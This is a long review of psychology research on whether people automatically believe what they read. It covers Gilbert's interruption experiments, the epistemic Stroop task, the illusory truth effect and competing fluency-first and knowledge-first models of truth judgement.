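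The second experiment tested whether people can decide in advance to be sceptical. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men, with a label saying whether each man's happiness was true or false. Sometimes the label came first, so the women knew before seeing a false smile that they should not believe it. On some trials they also had to say whether a tone was high or low. The tone task again had little effect on accuracy for the true smiles, which the women identified correctly 60% of the time without it and 65% with it. Accuracy for the false smiles fell from 65% to 35% with the task, and seeing the label first did not help.

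If the women were right about 65% of the true smiles and 35% of the false ones after an interruption, they called 65% of both kinds genuine, so the labels had no visible effect on their answers. They may have stored every smile as genuine and then failed to correct the false ones, or they may have forgotten the labels and guessed.

A simple model shows what the guessing explanation would require. Let *m* be the share of labels that the women remembered, and *g* the share of the other smiles that they guessed were genuine. They would then be right about *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* of the true smiles and *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) of the false ones, which add up to 1 + *m*. Without the tone, the sum was 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25, so *m* is 0.25 and *g* is about 0.47. With the tone, the sum was 1.00, so *m* is 0 and *g* is 0.65. The women would have had to lean towards "genuine" after an interruption, but not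 when they had forgotten a label for some other reason. This counts against the idea that people guess the same way whenever they forget, but it rests on only 36 answers about interrupted false smiles, since Gilbert and colleagues had to drop two of the women.

In the third experiment, which used no tones, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then read sentences about glarks, judging whether some were true and speed-reading others. Students correctly rejected 83.1% of the false sentences that they had not seen before, but only 75.5% of those that they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. This drop might be an instance of the illusory truth effect, but seeing a sentence twice was not enough to cause it, because students who had judged a false sentence the first time did better the second time.

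### Prison sentences from distracted readers

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether people act on such beliefs. In two of their three experiments, participants read reports about a criminal defendant in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in some reports and less serious in others. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers crawling across the screen. All participants then recommended a prison sentence.

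Readers who could ignore the numbers recommended prison terms averaging 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it seem worse. In the third experiment, participants read about a college student and said how much they liked the student. Time pressure had the same kind of effect as distraction.

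The false statements affected readers' decisions as well as their answers in a memory test, even though clear labels marked which statements to ignore. But readers could not have checked the statements, because nobody has prior knowledge of an invented defendant, or of twyrins and glarks. These experiments test whether people can remember being told that a statement is false, which is different from checking a claim against what one already knows.

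### What a false statement tells the reader

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov argued in 2005 that people can suspend belief in a statement, and that this depends on how informative the statement is when it is false. Someone who learns that "the shop is open" is false can simply remember that the shop is closed, without storing the original sentence and a "false" label. But a student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor knows almost nothing about twyrins, because a twyrin could still be anything else. If Hasson and colleagues are right, Gilbert and colleagues made disbelief unusually hard by choosing statements like the one about the twyrin.

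Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, apply the same idea to response times. People take longer to process a denial, such as "The star is not above the cross", than the matching affirmation. Defenders of the Spinozan view have treated this as a sign that people accept the affirmation first. Street and Kingstone reply that affirmations usually carry more information, which could explain the difference without any initial acceptance.

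Informativeness better explains why a false definition is hard to retain than why people then call it true. A student who learned nothing useful about twyrins might be expected to press "no information" instead.

### Claims that readers know to be false

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the vocabulary experiment with claims about the real world to find out whether knowledge protects distracted readers. They first asked a separate group of students to judge a large set of claims and say how certain they were. They then chose some claims that these students were sure about, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible", and others that they disagreed on, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Toothpaste contains sulfur". Thirty-six psychology students then read 96 claims labelled "true" or "false", heard a tone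 on half of the trials, and later answered questions about the claims under time pressure.

The tone did not affect the true claims. For the false ones, its effect depended on what the students already believed:

| False statements | Correct without the tone | Correct with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up definitions (Gilbert and colleagues) | 55% | 35% |
| Real claims, weak beliefs (Richter and colleagues) | 55% | 45% |
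| Real claims, strong beliefs (Richter and colleagues) | 83% | 79% |

The drop of four percentage points in the last row was nearly, but not quite, statistically significant. Strong beliefs clearly reduced the tone's harmful effect but may not have eliminated it.

The last row also has a simpler explanation. A student who missed the label on "Soft soap is edible" could still have answered correctly by thinking about soap during the test. To check for this, Richter and colleagues varied how long the students had to answer and added questions about claims the students had not seen. When the time limit fell from about 2.4 seconds to 1.4 seconds, accuracy dropped steeply for most claims, but less for claims that the students had already read and had strong beliefs about. This suggests that they had done some of the checking when they first read those claims.

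In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the labels and used only claims that people were sure about. They told half of the students to remember whether each claim was true and the other half just to remember the claims. Students answered 82% of the questions correctly whether or not they had heard a tone. The instructions made no reliable difference, as would be expected if people check such claims without being told to. But with 38 students, the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the instructions.

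### The epistemic Stroop task

The epistemic Stroop task provides better evidence that people check claims without meaning to. In this task, which Richter and colleagues modelled on the colour-naming Stroop task, people judge the spelling of a word, and the truth or falsity of the sentence containing it interferes with their judgments even though it is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose the sentence is "Epidemics are harmless". The word "Epidemics" appears on the screen for three-quarters of a second, followed by "are" and then "harmless". A tone sounds 400 milliseconds after "harmless" appears, and the participant has to say whether that word is spelled correctly. The right answer is "yes", but a participant who has noticed that the sentence is false may already be inclined to say "no", and has to overcome this first. If the sentence is true but the last word is misspelled, as in "Epidemics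 are dangeruos", the right answer is "no" and the participant may be inclined to say "yes".

In the first version of the task, with 32 students, correct "yes" answers took 893 milliseconds when the sentence was false and 744 when it was true, a difference of 149 milliseconds. "No" answers were also slower after false sentences, but only by 46 milliseconds. The comparison between these two differences is what matters, because a strange sentence might slow down any answer. A second version showed the words faster, for either 300 or 600 milliseconds each, and produced a clearer conflict in both directions:

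| | "Yes" (spelling correct) | "No" (spelling wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence | 697 ms | 758 ms |
| False sentence | 912 ms | 790 ms |

The students had no reason to think about epidemics, and doing so slowed them at their task. If people could put off validation until they needed it, they would presumably have done so here. The interference therefore suggests that validation is involuntary, at least for claims like these. The interference does not seem to come from word association. Richter and colleagues used a statistical analysis of large collections of text to measure how closely the words in each sentence were related, and this did not explain the results.

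The task is limited because its sentences were only three words long and nearly everyone in the earlier group had agreed about whether they were true. Judging spelling also involves deciding whether something is correct, which might make people more critical than they are during ordinary reading. And an urge to answer "no" that lasts less than a second is not the same as a settled belief that the sentence is false.

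### Reading times and eye movements

Studies of reading times avoid putting participants in a critical frame of mind, because participants only have to read. In one that Richter and colleagues review, Murray Singer gave people everyday stories in which some sentences were false, given the story and general knowledge. Readers slowed down at those sentences, even though they had no particular plan to verify anything.

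An earlier experiment by Singer suggests that, as well as slowing down, readers recall the fact a story contradicts in order to make sense of the story. Some participants read, "Dorothy poured the bucket of water on the bonfire. The fire grew hotter." They then answered "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than people who had read two sentences in which one event merely followed the other.

Eye-tracking can show where in a sentence readers start to have trouble. In a 2004 study by Keith Rayner and colleagues, readers faltered as soon as they reached the word "carrots" in a sentence about someone using a pump to inflate carrots. When the sentence described someone using an axe to chop carrots, which is odd but possible, the disruption came later. Readers seem to detect an obvious clash almost at once but need further processing to detect a milder one.

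Readers don't notice every contradiction. In the experiments that Richter and colleagues review, people noticed a contradiction with an earlier part of a story when that part was still active in working memory. They could easily miss one between the first and last pages of a long report. False claims about unfamiliar material are even harder to notice, since a reader who knows nothing about krypton has no knowledge to check them against. Richter and colleagues add that people absorbed in fiction seem to check less. Even a reader who slows down may only have registered that something is odd, without deciding that it is false.

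### When people can say that they are unsure

Street and Kingstone proposed that distraction makes people call false things true because it leaves them undecided, and undecided people guess from what they know about the situation. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, the sensible guess is usually "true". Where lying is more common, people should guess "false" more often, and police officers do tend to judge that suspects are lying. Street and Kingstone call this the "informed Cartesian" account.

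Their experiment followed Gilbert and colleagues' design. Participants watched 20 silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday, each followed by the word "Lie" or "Truth". On eight trials, participants also had to respond to a tone. Later they saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall the label. Half the participants could answer only "lie" or "truth", and the other half could also answer "unsure".

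Participants who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" answered "truth" 56% of the time after an interruption and 47% of the time without one. When participants could also say they were unsure, "truth" made up 51% of the remaining answers after an interruption and 48% without one, and the difference was not reliable. Adding the "unsure" option reduced "truth" answers but not "lie" answers, as one would expect if some of the "truth" answers had been guesses.

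This is a serious but not decisive problem for the strict Spinozan view, on which interrupted participants should believe the speaker whether or not they have an "unsure" button. Street and Kingstone left the "unsure" answers, about 10% of the total, out of the comparison. Some of these could have come from people who leaned towards "truth" without much confidence, which is different from having no belief. In the vocabulary experiment, students who couldn't remember the label for "twyrin" could have pressed "no information", but interruption still made students remember more false definitions as true. So having to choose between two answers cannot explain all of the original results.

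People's guesses may also depend on the claim itself. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the vocabulary experiment with plausible and implausible claims about the real world. Participants mistook false claims for true ones more often than true ones for false when the claims were plausible, but did the opposite when they were implausible. If people began by accepting every claim, they should have leaned towards "true" in both cases.

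### Falsehoods that people believe without distraction

Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias*, found that people also believe labelled falsehoods when nothing distracts them, which challenges the assumption above that distraction causes the problem. Participants heard two reports of armed robberies, each read by a man and a woman, and knew that one speaker would make only true statements and the other only false ones. The false statements made one robber seem worse, for instance by describing violence, and the other seem less bad. Participants then rated each robber on several scales, including a prison sentence of up to ten years, and tried to remember which statements had been true.

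In the first experiment, with 72 people, those who received only the basic payment rated the first robber 0.74 points more severely than the second. The false information had no reliable effect on the ratings of those who could earn five euros more per report for recommending a fair sentence.

A second experiment, with more than 280 people online, varied what the bonus was for and when participants heard about it:

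| Bonus | Difference in severity due to false information |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| For a fair sentence, announced before listening | 0.47 |
| For remembering what was true, announced before listening | 0.84 |
| For a fair sentence, announced after listening | 1.25 |

The bonus reduced the influence of false information only when participants knew about it in advance. This makes sense if the effort goes into keeping track of the labels while listening. Participants who haven't kept track of the labels can do little to recover them once the reports are over, however much they now care about the answer.

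However, Pantazi and colleagues point out that participants may simply have stopped listening to the unreliable speaker, rather than using the extra effort to disbelieve what they heard. A result from the second experiment fits this explanation. People who knew about a bonus in advance were more likely than those with no bonus to mistake false statements from the reports for new ones. Participants also knew exactly which speaker to distrust, an advantage people seldom have when they come across false claims elsewhere.

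Pantazi and colleagues conclude that believing what one hears is a strong default but not an inevitable part of understanding it. They cite their earlier finding that distraction does not change the size of the bias. If that finding is right, the extra errors that Gilbert and colleagues found under distraction are weaker evidence for a separate, effortful step than they first appeared. A defender of the Spinozan view could reply that following two speakers through a crime report is already quite demanding, so these listeners may have had little attention to spare.

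### The current defence of the Spinozan view

The Spinozan view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argued that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false, because belief formation is "initially insensitive to our background beliefs". Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, extend this argument. On their account, people accept any statement they think of by default, without needing a mechanism for acceptance, and a separate system can then reject the statement if they have attention to spare.

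They suggest that this arrangement evolved because perception is usually accurate, so animals that took what they saw at face value would rarely have suffered for it. People needed to screen what they heard only once they began to communicate in more complex ways, and by then they were already in the habit of accepting.

Porot and Mandelbaum dismiss the idea that people are merely guessing, for two reasons. First, the critics usually rely on experiments without cognitive load, even though load is supposed to be what keeps people from rejecting a claim. This is a fair point about some of the studies, but not about Street and Kingstone's experiment, which interrupted people with the same kind of tone as the original. Second, in an unpublished study of skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, misremembering a false sentence as true seemed to produce a different response from the opposite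 mistake. If the result holds up, it would suggest that the two mistakes are not both simple guesses, but it would not show that people believed the sentence when they first read it.

They also cite evidence that a "true" or "false" label works better after a headline than alongside it. They attribute this to people being unable to take in a startling headline and attach a label to it at the same time. This explanation is plausible, but it requires only that attaching a label takes attention, which most Cartesians could accept.

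The epistemic Stroop task is harder for the Spinozan view to explain. A defender could say that the students briefly accepted "Epidemics are harmless" and then rejected it within a fraction of a second. Richter and colleagues admit that their results cannot rule this out, and say that the results limit the Spinozan model without refuting it. But if people can reject a sentence that quickly, without trying to and while doing something else, rejection took little effort in this case. Such a brief belief would also have little effect on what people later think or do. Whether rejection takes effort matters more for explaining why people accept false claims than whether acceptance comes first.

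### Which part of disbelief is costly?

Both sets of results make sense if noticing a conflict with strong, easily retrieved knowledge takes little effort, while remembering a "false" label or weighing weak knowledge takes much more. To explain the difference, Richter and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows what soap is can picture it as inedible and remember that. A reader who learns that "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" is false, but knows little about aspirin, has no such alternative to picture, so they have to remember the sentence and keep it linked to its "false" label.

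If this is right, distraction should reduce accuracy more as knowledge gets weaker. The tone reduced accuracy by 4 points for false claims that people had strong beliefs about, 10 for those they had weak beliefs about, and 20 for definitions of nonsense words. The last figure comes from a different laboratory and test, so the comparison is rough, but the order is as expected. Motivation should also help people remember labels more than it helps them notice obvious falsehoods. The bonuses in the robbery experiments reduced the influence of labelled falsehoods, while telling students to attend to truth made no difference with well-known facts. But money and instructions are different kinds of motivation, and none of these experiments tested both on both kinds of material.

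The explanation does not account for why people's mistakes so often lean towards "true". That requires a further assumption, such as that people accept claims by default or that they guess based on what is usually true. Vorms and colleagues found that the lean reversed for implausible claims, which favours the guessing account.

It has not been tested very hard either. Pressing a button when a tone sounds is a brief, minor distraction. If people who had to hold six digits in mind began to accept that soft soap is edible, that would show that noticing the conflict takes effort after all. Such an experiment should include an "unsure" option and test both weak and strong knowledge, to distinguish failing to notice the conflict from guessing.

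Explanations based on accessible knowledge also risk being circular, because whenever a reader misses a falsehood, one can say afterwards that their knowledge was not accessible enough. Richter and colleagues avoided this by measuring how certain a separate group was of each claim beforehand. But certainty is not enough for readers to detect an error, since people who know about Noah still miss the one in the Moses question. Effortless validation therefore seems to depend on how different the claim is from the truth as well as on what the reader knows. Readers may notice edible soap and inflated carrots without effort but miss a wrong name that closely resembles the right one.

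## Experiments on false claims that people have the knowledge to reject

As the question about Moses and the ark showed, people can miss a wrong name even when they know the right one, apparently because they accept a partial match with what they remember. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) gives another example: "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" Someone who answers "a whale" has accepted Joshua in place of Jonah, another biblical figure with a similar name.

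People may miss a wrong name in a trick question partly because they are working out the answer to something else. More surprisingly, people in some experiments on repetition make mistakes even when the experimenter asks them directly whether a statement is true, lets them take their time, and confirms that they know the fact.

### The repetition experiment

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated each time and the rest were new. Over the sessions, people became more likely to rate the repeated statements as true than the new ones, as De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues recount in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* (2020).

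Many later experiments have two phases in one session. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements and usually do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The size of the illusory truth effect is the difference between their judgements of repeated and new statements. Experimenters vary which statements each participant sees twice, so that this difference comes from the repetition rather than the statements.

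The usual explanation is processing fluency. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, found that repetition increases fluency automatically, but that people can change how they interpret that ease, for instance when they learn that all the earlier statements were false.

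Fluency may not fully explain why repetition makes statements seem truer. In a doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2025), Oliver Schmidt made some statements grammatically more complex, which should have made them seem less true. In the first two experiments, repetition affected how true the statements seemed, but complexity did not. Schmidt could explain this only by assuming that people had discounted the difficulty, and noted that a theory that allows this assumption is hard to disprove.

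The main alternative to the fluency theory is the referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017. It holds that a statement activates related items in memory, and people judge the statement true if many items become active and fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between these items. Psychologists often describe fluency as a shortcut that saves people the effort of searching memory, but in the referential theory there is no separate search to skip, because repetition and knowledge act on the same network at the same time.

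### Repeating what people know to be false

Researchers long assumed that repetition affects belief only in claims that people cannot judge from memory. Most experiments used obscure statements, such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal" (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021, *Judging fast and slow*). Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements that contradicted well-known facts.

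The researchers measured knowledge both with norms, which show how many people in an earlier sample knew each fact, and with a quiz that each participant took after the experiment. By either measure, repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew the relevant facts, and the effect was about as large as when they didn't.

Brashier and colleagues later used a similar quiz. Students rated statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), then chose between "cheetah", "leopard" and "don't know". Among students who had first rated statements for interest, the average rating of statements they knew to be false was 2.66 when the statement was new and 2.95 when it was repeated. Both averages are on the "false" side of the scale, so repetition mostly made the students less sure that these statements were false rather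 than persuading them that they were true.

How well the students "knew better" is also uncertain. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, point out that this kind of quiz shows people the right answer next to the wrong one, while the judging task shows only the wrong one. Someone might pick "cheetah" from a list without having thought of cheetahs when reading about the leopard. Norms are an even looser measure of knowledge. The 2015 study counted a falsehood as "known" if 60% of the earlier sample had judged it correctly, so as many as four in ten people may not have known the fact.

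### Does the feeling or the fact come first?

Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh also compared two mathematical models of the judgement. Both contain three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person uses their knowledge, *F* is the chance that they rely on fluency, and *G* is the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on.

In the fluency-first model, people begin with how the statement feels. With probability *F* they call it true for that reason and never consult their knowledge. Otherwise they search memory, and guess if the search fails. The chance that they call a false statement true is:

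*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

In the knowledge-first model, people begin by searching memory, and fluency matters only if they find nothing. The chance of calling a false statement true is then:

(1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

If *K* = 0.6, *F* = 0.2 and *G* = 0.5, the fluency-first model gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the knowledge-first model gives 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24. The difference, 0.12, is *K* × *F*, the share of occasions on which a person has both the relevant fact and a feeling of ease. The models differ only in which of the two determines the person's answer on those occasions.

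The models therefore agree when people know nothing (*K* = 0) and, for a given level of fluency, differ most when people always have the fact available (*K* = 1). The next table shows the chance of calling a falsehood true if repetition raises *F* from 0.2 to 0.4 and *G* stays at 0.5:

| Knowledge | Fluency first: new → repeated | Knowledge first: new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
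| *K* = 0.6 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| *K* = 1 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0 → 0 |

In the fluency-first model, the more people know, the more often repetition leads them to call a falsehood true. People who know nothing already call many falsehoods true by guessing, which leaves fewer answers for fluency to change. In the knowledge-first model, the effect of repetition shrinks to zero as knowledge becomes perfect.

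The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge, and called this "an accurate and cognitively inexpensive strategy". This is close to the effort explanation, in which people skip searching their memory because the feeling of ease is usually right and takes no effort.

### Re-examining the models

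Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, worked out what each model implies for discernment and response bias. In the knowledge-first model, the gap between the share of true statements and the share of false statements that people call true is *K*. Repetition makes people more likely to call both kinds true but doesn't change the gap. In the fluency-first model, the gap is (1 − *F*)*K*, so repetition, which raises *F*, makes people worse at telling true from false. With *K* = 0.6, for example, raising *F* from 0.2 to 0.4 narrows the gap from 0.48 to 0.36.

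To separate the two accounts, Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments in which they varied the share of true statements in the test phase and told participants about it. Someone who expects mostly true statements should guess "true" more often without knowing any more facts. The results supported reduced discernment, as in the fluency-first model. But Schmidt and Heck could not reject the response-bias account under the assumption that people use their knowledge more often for true statements than for false ones.

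Let *K*ₜ be the chance of using knowledge for a true statement, *K*ᵤ the chance for an untrue one, and *g* the chance of answering "true" when knowledge fails. In the knowledge-first model, the gap between the rates of "true" answers to true and untrue statements is then *K*ₜ − (*K*ₜ − *K*ᵤ)*g*. Repetition raises *g*, which narrows the gap whenever *K*ₜ is larger than *K*ᵤ. A greater tendency to answer "true" can therefore, on its own, look like a loss of discernment.

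Shechter and Klauer give two reasons to expect this difference. First, a true statement resembles the stored fact more closely than a false one does, so it is a better reminder. Second, someone who has retrieved the fact must still notice that the false statement conflicts with it, and people seem to fail at this step in the Moses illusion.

Shechter and Klauer also found a flaw in the original knowledge-first model. It contains *F* and *G* only in the combination *F* + (1 − *F*)*G*, which equals 0.6 whether *F* is 0.2 and *G* is 0.5 or the other way round, so no data could distinguish the two cases. They merged *F* and *G* and added a separate boost for repetition. When they applied the revised models to seven earlier data sets, neither did clearly better, and the data from 2015 could not settle the question. For example, the results of a study with children favoured the fluency-first model,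 while those of a study with five levels of knowledge favoured the knowledge-first model.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments, with 324 participants in total, to bring participants' knowledge closer to the level at which the models differ most. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obviously implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised the number of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, but the fluency-first model fitted them poorly, even in a version that allowed repetition to add less fluency to implausible statements.

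In the second experiment, 126 German students read a helpful or unhelpful cue before each statement. For example, the helpful cue for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Unhelpful cues were about something unrelated. Helpful cues made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, and the knowledge-first model again fitted the answers better than the fluency-first model.

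The new data therefore favour the knowledge-first model, but they leave some questions open. In the second experiment, the better model still fitted badly by the usual statistical test, and the helpful cues did not reduce the effect of repetition. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which neither model predicts. In the first experiment, it had a small effect even on obvious falsehoods, though the knowledge-first model can allow for this if a few people fail to use their knowledge. Aktepe and Heck, in *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth*, note that earlier studies of highly implausible statements have conflicting results. Some evidence suggests that repetition can make even "The Earth is a perfect square" seem more true.

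Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed how long people took to read and answer questions. People read repeated questions faster and were more inclined to answer "true". When the analysis included reading time, they also seemed to gather evidence for "true" faster, possibly because they had begun to do so while reading. If so, knowledge and fluency may both affect people's judgements before they finish reading the sentence, and asking which comes first may be too simple.

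Even so, the knowledge-first result suggests that people who show "knowledge neglect" probably go by a feeling of fluency because the relevant fact did not come to mind, or because they failed to see that it conflicted with the claim. In the fluency-first model, they have the fact available and let the feeling overrule it.

### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effects from 182 studies, with 31,184 participants. Imprecise studies tended to report larger effects, and few of them reported negative or statistically non-significant results, which suggests that some such results were never published. After a correction for this, repetition raised judgements of truth by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), a small effect by the usual conventions.

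The size depended mainly on what happened when people first saw the statement:

| Condition | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| First task: reading or listening only | 0.47 |
| First task: a judgement unrelated to truth | 0.42 |
| First task: judging truth | 0.10 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
| A sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 |
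| At the test: 5 seconds or less to judge | 0.42 |
| At the test: as long as people wanted | 0.37 |

When signs such as labels, feedback or information about an unreliable source indicated that a statement was false, repetition made it seem less true on average. The estimate for people who first judged truth was close to zero, with a confidence interval that included zero. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because the headline format makes people more cautious.

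Most of these comparisons are between different studies, which also differed in other ways, and the figures in the table do not adjust for that. The features that Ye and colleagues examined, which did not include prior knowledge, together accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies. Since a typical experiment uses statements that people are unlikely to know, the average of 0.37 is weak evidence about the effect of repeating something people know to be false.

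### Taking away time and attention

If people rely on fluency to save effort, repetition should have a larger effect when effort is harder or people care less. Nadarevic and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Garcia-Marques and others varied both. They asked some participants for careful judgements and others for intuitive ones, and had some remember eight letters while judging. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored 1.1 points higher than new ones among careful participants with nothing to remember, and 1.4 points higher among intuitive participants who had to remember the letters. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

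Nadarevic and colleagues expected deadlines to have a stronger influence. In their first experiment, 70 students read obscure statements for three seconds each. Half then had 650 milliseconds to answer "true" or "false", and the others had no time limit. The hurried students took about a third of a second on average to answer and the others took more than two seconds, but repetition affected both groups about equally.

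Those students had little knowledge to neglect, so the second experiment was more informative. It included both difficult statements and easy ones, which more than 80% of people in a pretest had judged correctly. The 149 participants heard the statements through headphones, and half had to answer within one second of the end of each statement. Repetition had a smaller effect on the easy statements than on the difficult ones, but the deadline did not change the effect of repetition on either.

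In a third experiment, with 98 participants, Nadarevic and colleagues tried to create the conditions most likely to support the effort explanation. They told participants why accuracy mattered and promised them feedback on their performance. They based each hurried participant's deadline on that person's own speed, and reworded the repeated statements so that nobody could recognise them from the first few words. The deadline again made no reliable difference. Across the three experiments, the data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure does not increase the effect than if it does.

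Participants with a deadline of about a second were also no worse than the others at telling true statements from false ones. Nadarevic and colleagues took this as a sign that people retrieve the relevant knowledge quickly and with little effort, which fits the evidence on validation from the epistemic Stroop task.

A defender of the effort explanation could object that the deadline started too late. The recordings in the second experiment lasted about four seconds, and participants could search their memory while listening. The experiments therefore show that a few extra seconds of reflection add little, but not that retrieval takes no time. Deadlines also narrowed the difference in answering speed between new and repeated statements. If hurried participants had a weaker feeling of ease, they could have relied on that feeling more without the results showing it. Participants under time pressure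 also had nothing else to keep in mind, so the deadline may have left working memory free, unlike a task that requires remembering eight letters.

### People who think more

Some people find thinking easier or like it more, so comparing people offers another test. De keersmaecker and colleagues did this in seven studies with 2,196 participants in total. Depending on the study, they measured intelligence, need for closure, or a preference for analytic over intuitive thinking. Some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. Repetition had an effect in every study, and none of these traits consistently changed its size.

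This counts against the idea that only lazy or less able thinkers believe claims more when they are repeated. It is weaker evidence about whether people neglect what they know. Six of the studies used trivia such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi". Participants who don't know the answer can't find it by thinking harder, so even clever, careful ones have little to go on except how the statement feels. A better test would compare careful and careless thinkers on claims that both groups know to be false.

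An earlier study cited by Brashier and colleagues suggests what such a test might find. Repeating the claim about the leopard swayed younger adults but not older ones. Deliberate, controlled thinking tends to become less efficient with age, so older adults should have done worse if using one's knowledge depended mainly on it. They may instead have known the facts so well that the right answer came to mind unprompted.

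More thinking can even strengthen the effect of repetition. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, repetition had a larger effect on people who had first described how each statement related to themselves than on people who had only noted where it was on the screen. The first task takes more thought, but it doesn't involve checking whether the statement is true.

### Judging truth the first time

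Brashier and colleagues tested what happens if people ask that question at the start. In four experiments, some participants first rated statements for interest and others first rated them for truth. Everyone then judged the truth of old and new statements. In two of the experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a quiz at the end showed which facts each student knew. The table shows how much repetition raised the ratings of false statements on the six-point scale:

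| First task | Known to be false: same session | Known to be false: two days later | Not known: same session | Not known: two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | +0.29 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.15 | +0.17 |

Rating truth first removed the effect for falsehoods that the students had the knowledge to reject, and the benefit was still there two days later. (The two negative numbers are small enough to be due to chance.) Rating truth first did not help with the other falsehoods. If it had only made people sceptical or led them to spend longer on each statement, it should have helped with both kinds. Brashier and colleagues concluded that it had prompted people to use what they knew.

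In the first experiment, participants took an average of 5.63 seconds to rate a statement for truth, only about a second and a half longer than the 4.09 seconds they took to rate it for interest.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found a similar benefit for claims about products from invented brands, where knowledge could hardly have helped. They labelled some claims as advertising and some as the results of scientific studies. The 527 people who only read the claims found repeated ones truer, and the labels did not reliably affect their later ratings. For the 519 people who first judged whether the claims were true, repetition had no reliable effect, and they later rated repeated claims labelled as advertising slightly less true than other repeated claims.

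Nobody could have known facts about the invented brands. Bell and colleagues suggest that people store a "true" or "false" tag when they judge a claim and sometimes retrieve it later, so they have less need to rely on how the claim feels. The tags seem to fade, since in an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder with obscure statements, the benefit of judging truth first had disappeared after a week.

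This explanation does not fit easily with the results of Brashier and colleagues, whose students had also judged the unfamiliar falsehoods and should have stored tags for them. However, the materials and participants differed, and Bell and colleagues compared reading with judging across two separate experiments, without randomly assigning people to one or the other. Judging truth early may help in two ways, by bringing a known fact to mind and by leaving a verdict to remember. A known fact should protect people for longer, because they can use it to work out the verdict again if they forget it, but none of these experiments tested known falsehoods after more than two days.

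### What the pattern implies about effort

Retrieving a single, familiar fact seems to take little effort. Checking a claim against it takes an extra second and a half, and people use their knowledge just as well against a deadline. These findings fit poorly with the simplest version of the effort explanation, in which people neglect what they know because retrieving it is too much work. It is harder to get people to compare the claim with what they know at all, and to do so at a useful moment.

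The timing matters because all the participants eventually judged truth. Students who had rated interest first could have consulted their memory during the final test, but repetition still influenced them. Asking about accuracy apparently did not prevent this once a claim had become familiar. One explanation, based on the sufficiency principle, is that a familiar claim may leave people close enough to confident that they stop before comparing it with what they know, while people seeing it for the first time lack that feeling. Another, based on the knowledge-first model, is that an early judgement makes the right fact easier to retrieve later and so raises *K*. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring confidence at the first judgement and asking people at the test whether the correct fact had come to mind.

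The experiments also don't show why rating truth helps. It may remind people to use knowledge they were already willing to use, or it may make them care about accuracy because accuracy is now their task. Either explanation could also apply to accuracy prompts, which raise the question of truth before people share something.

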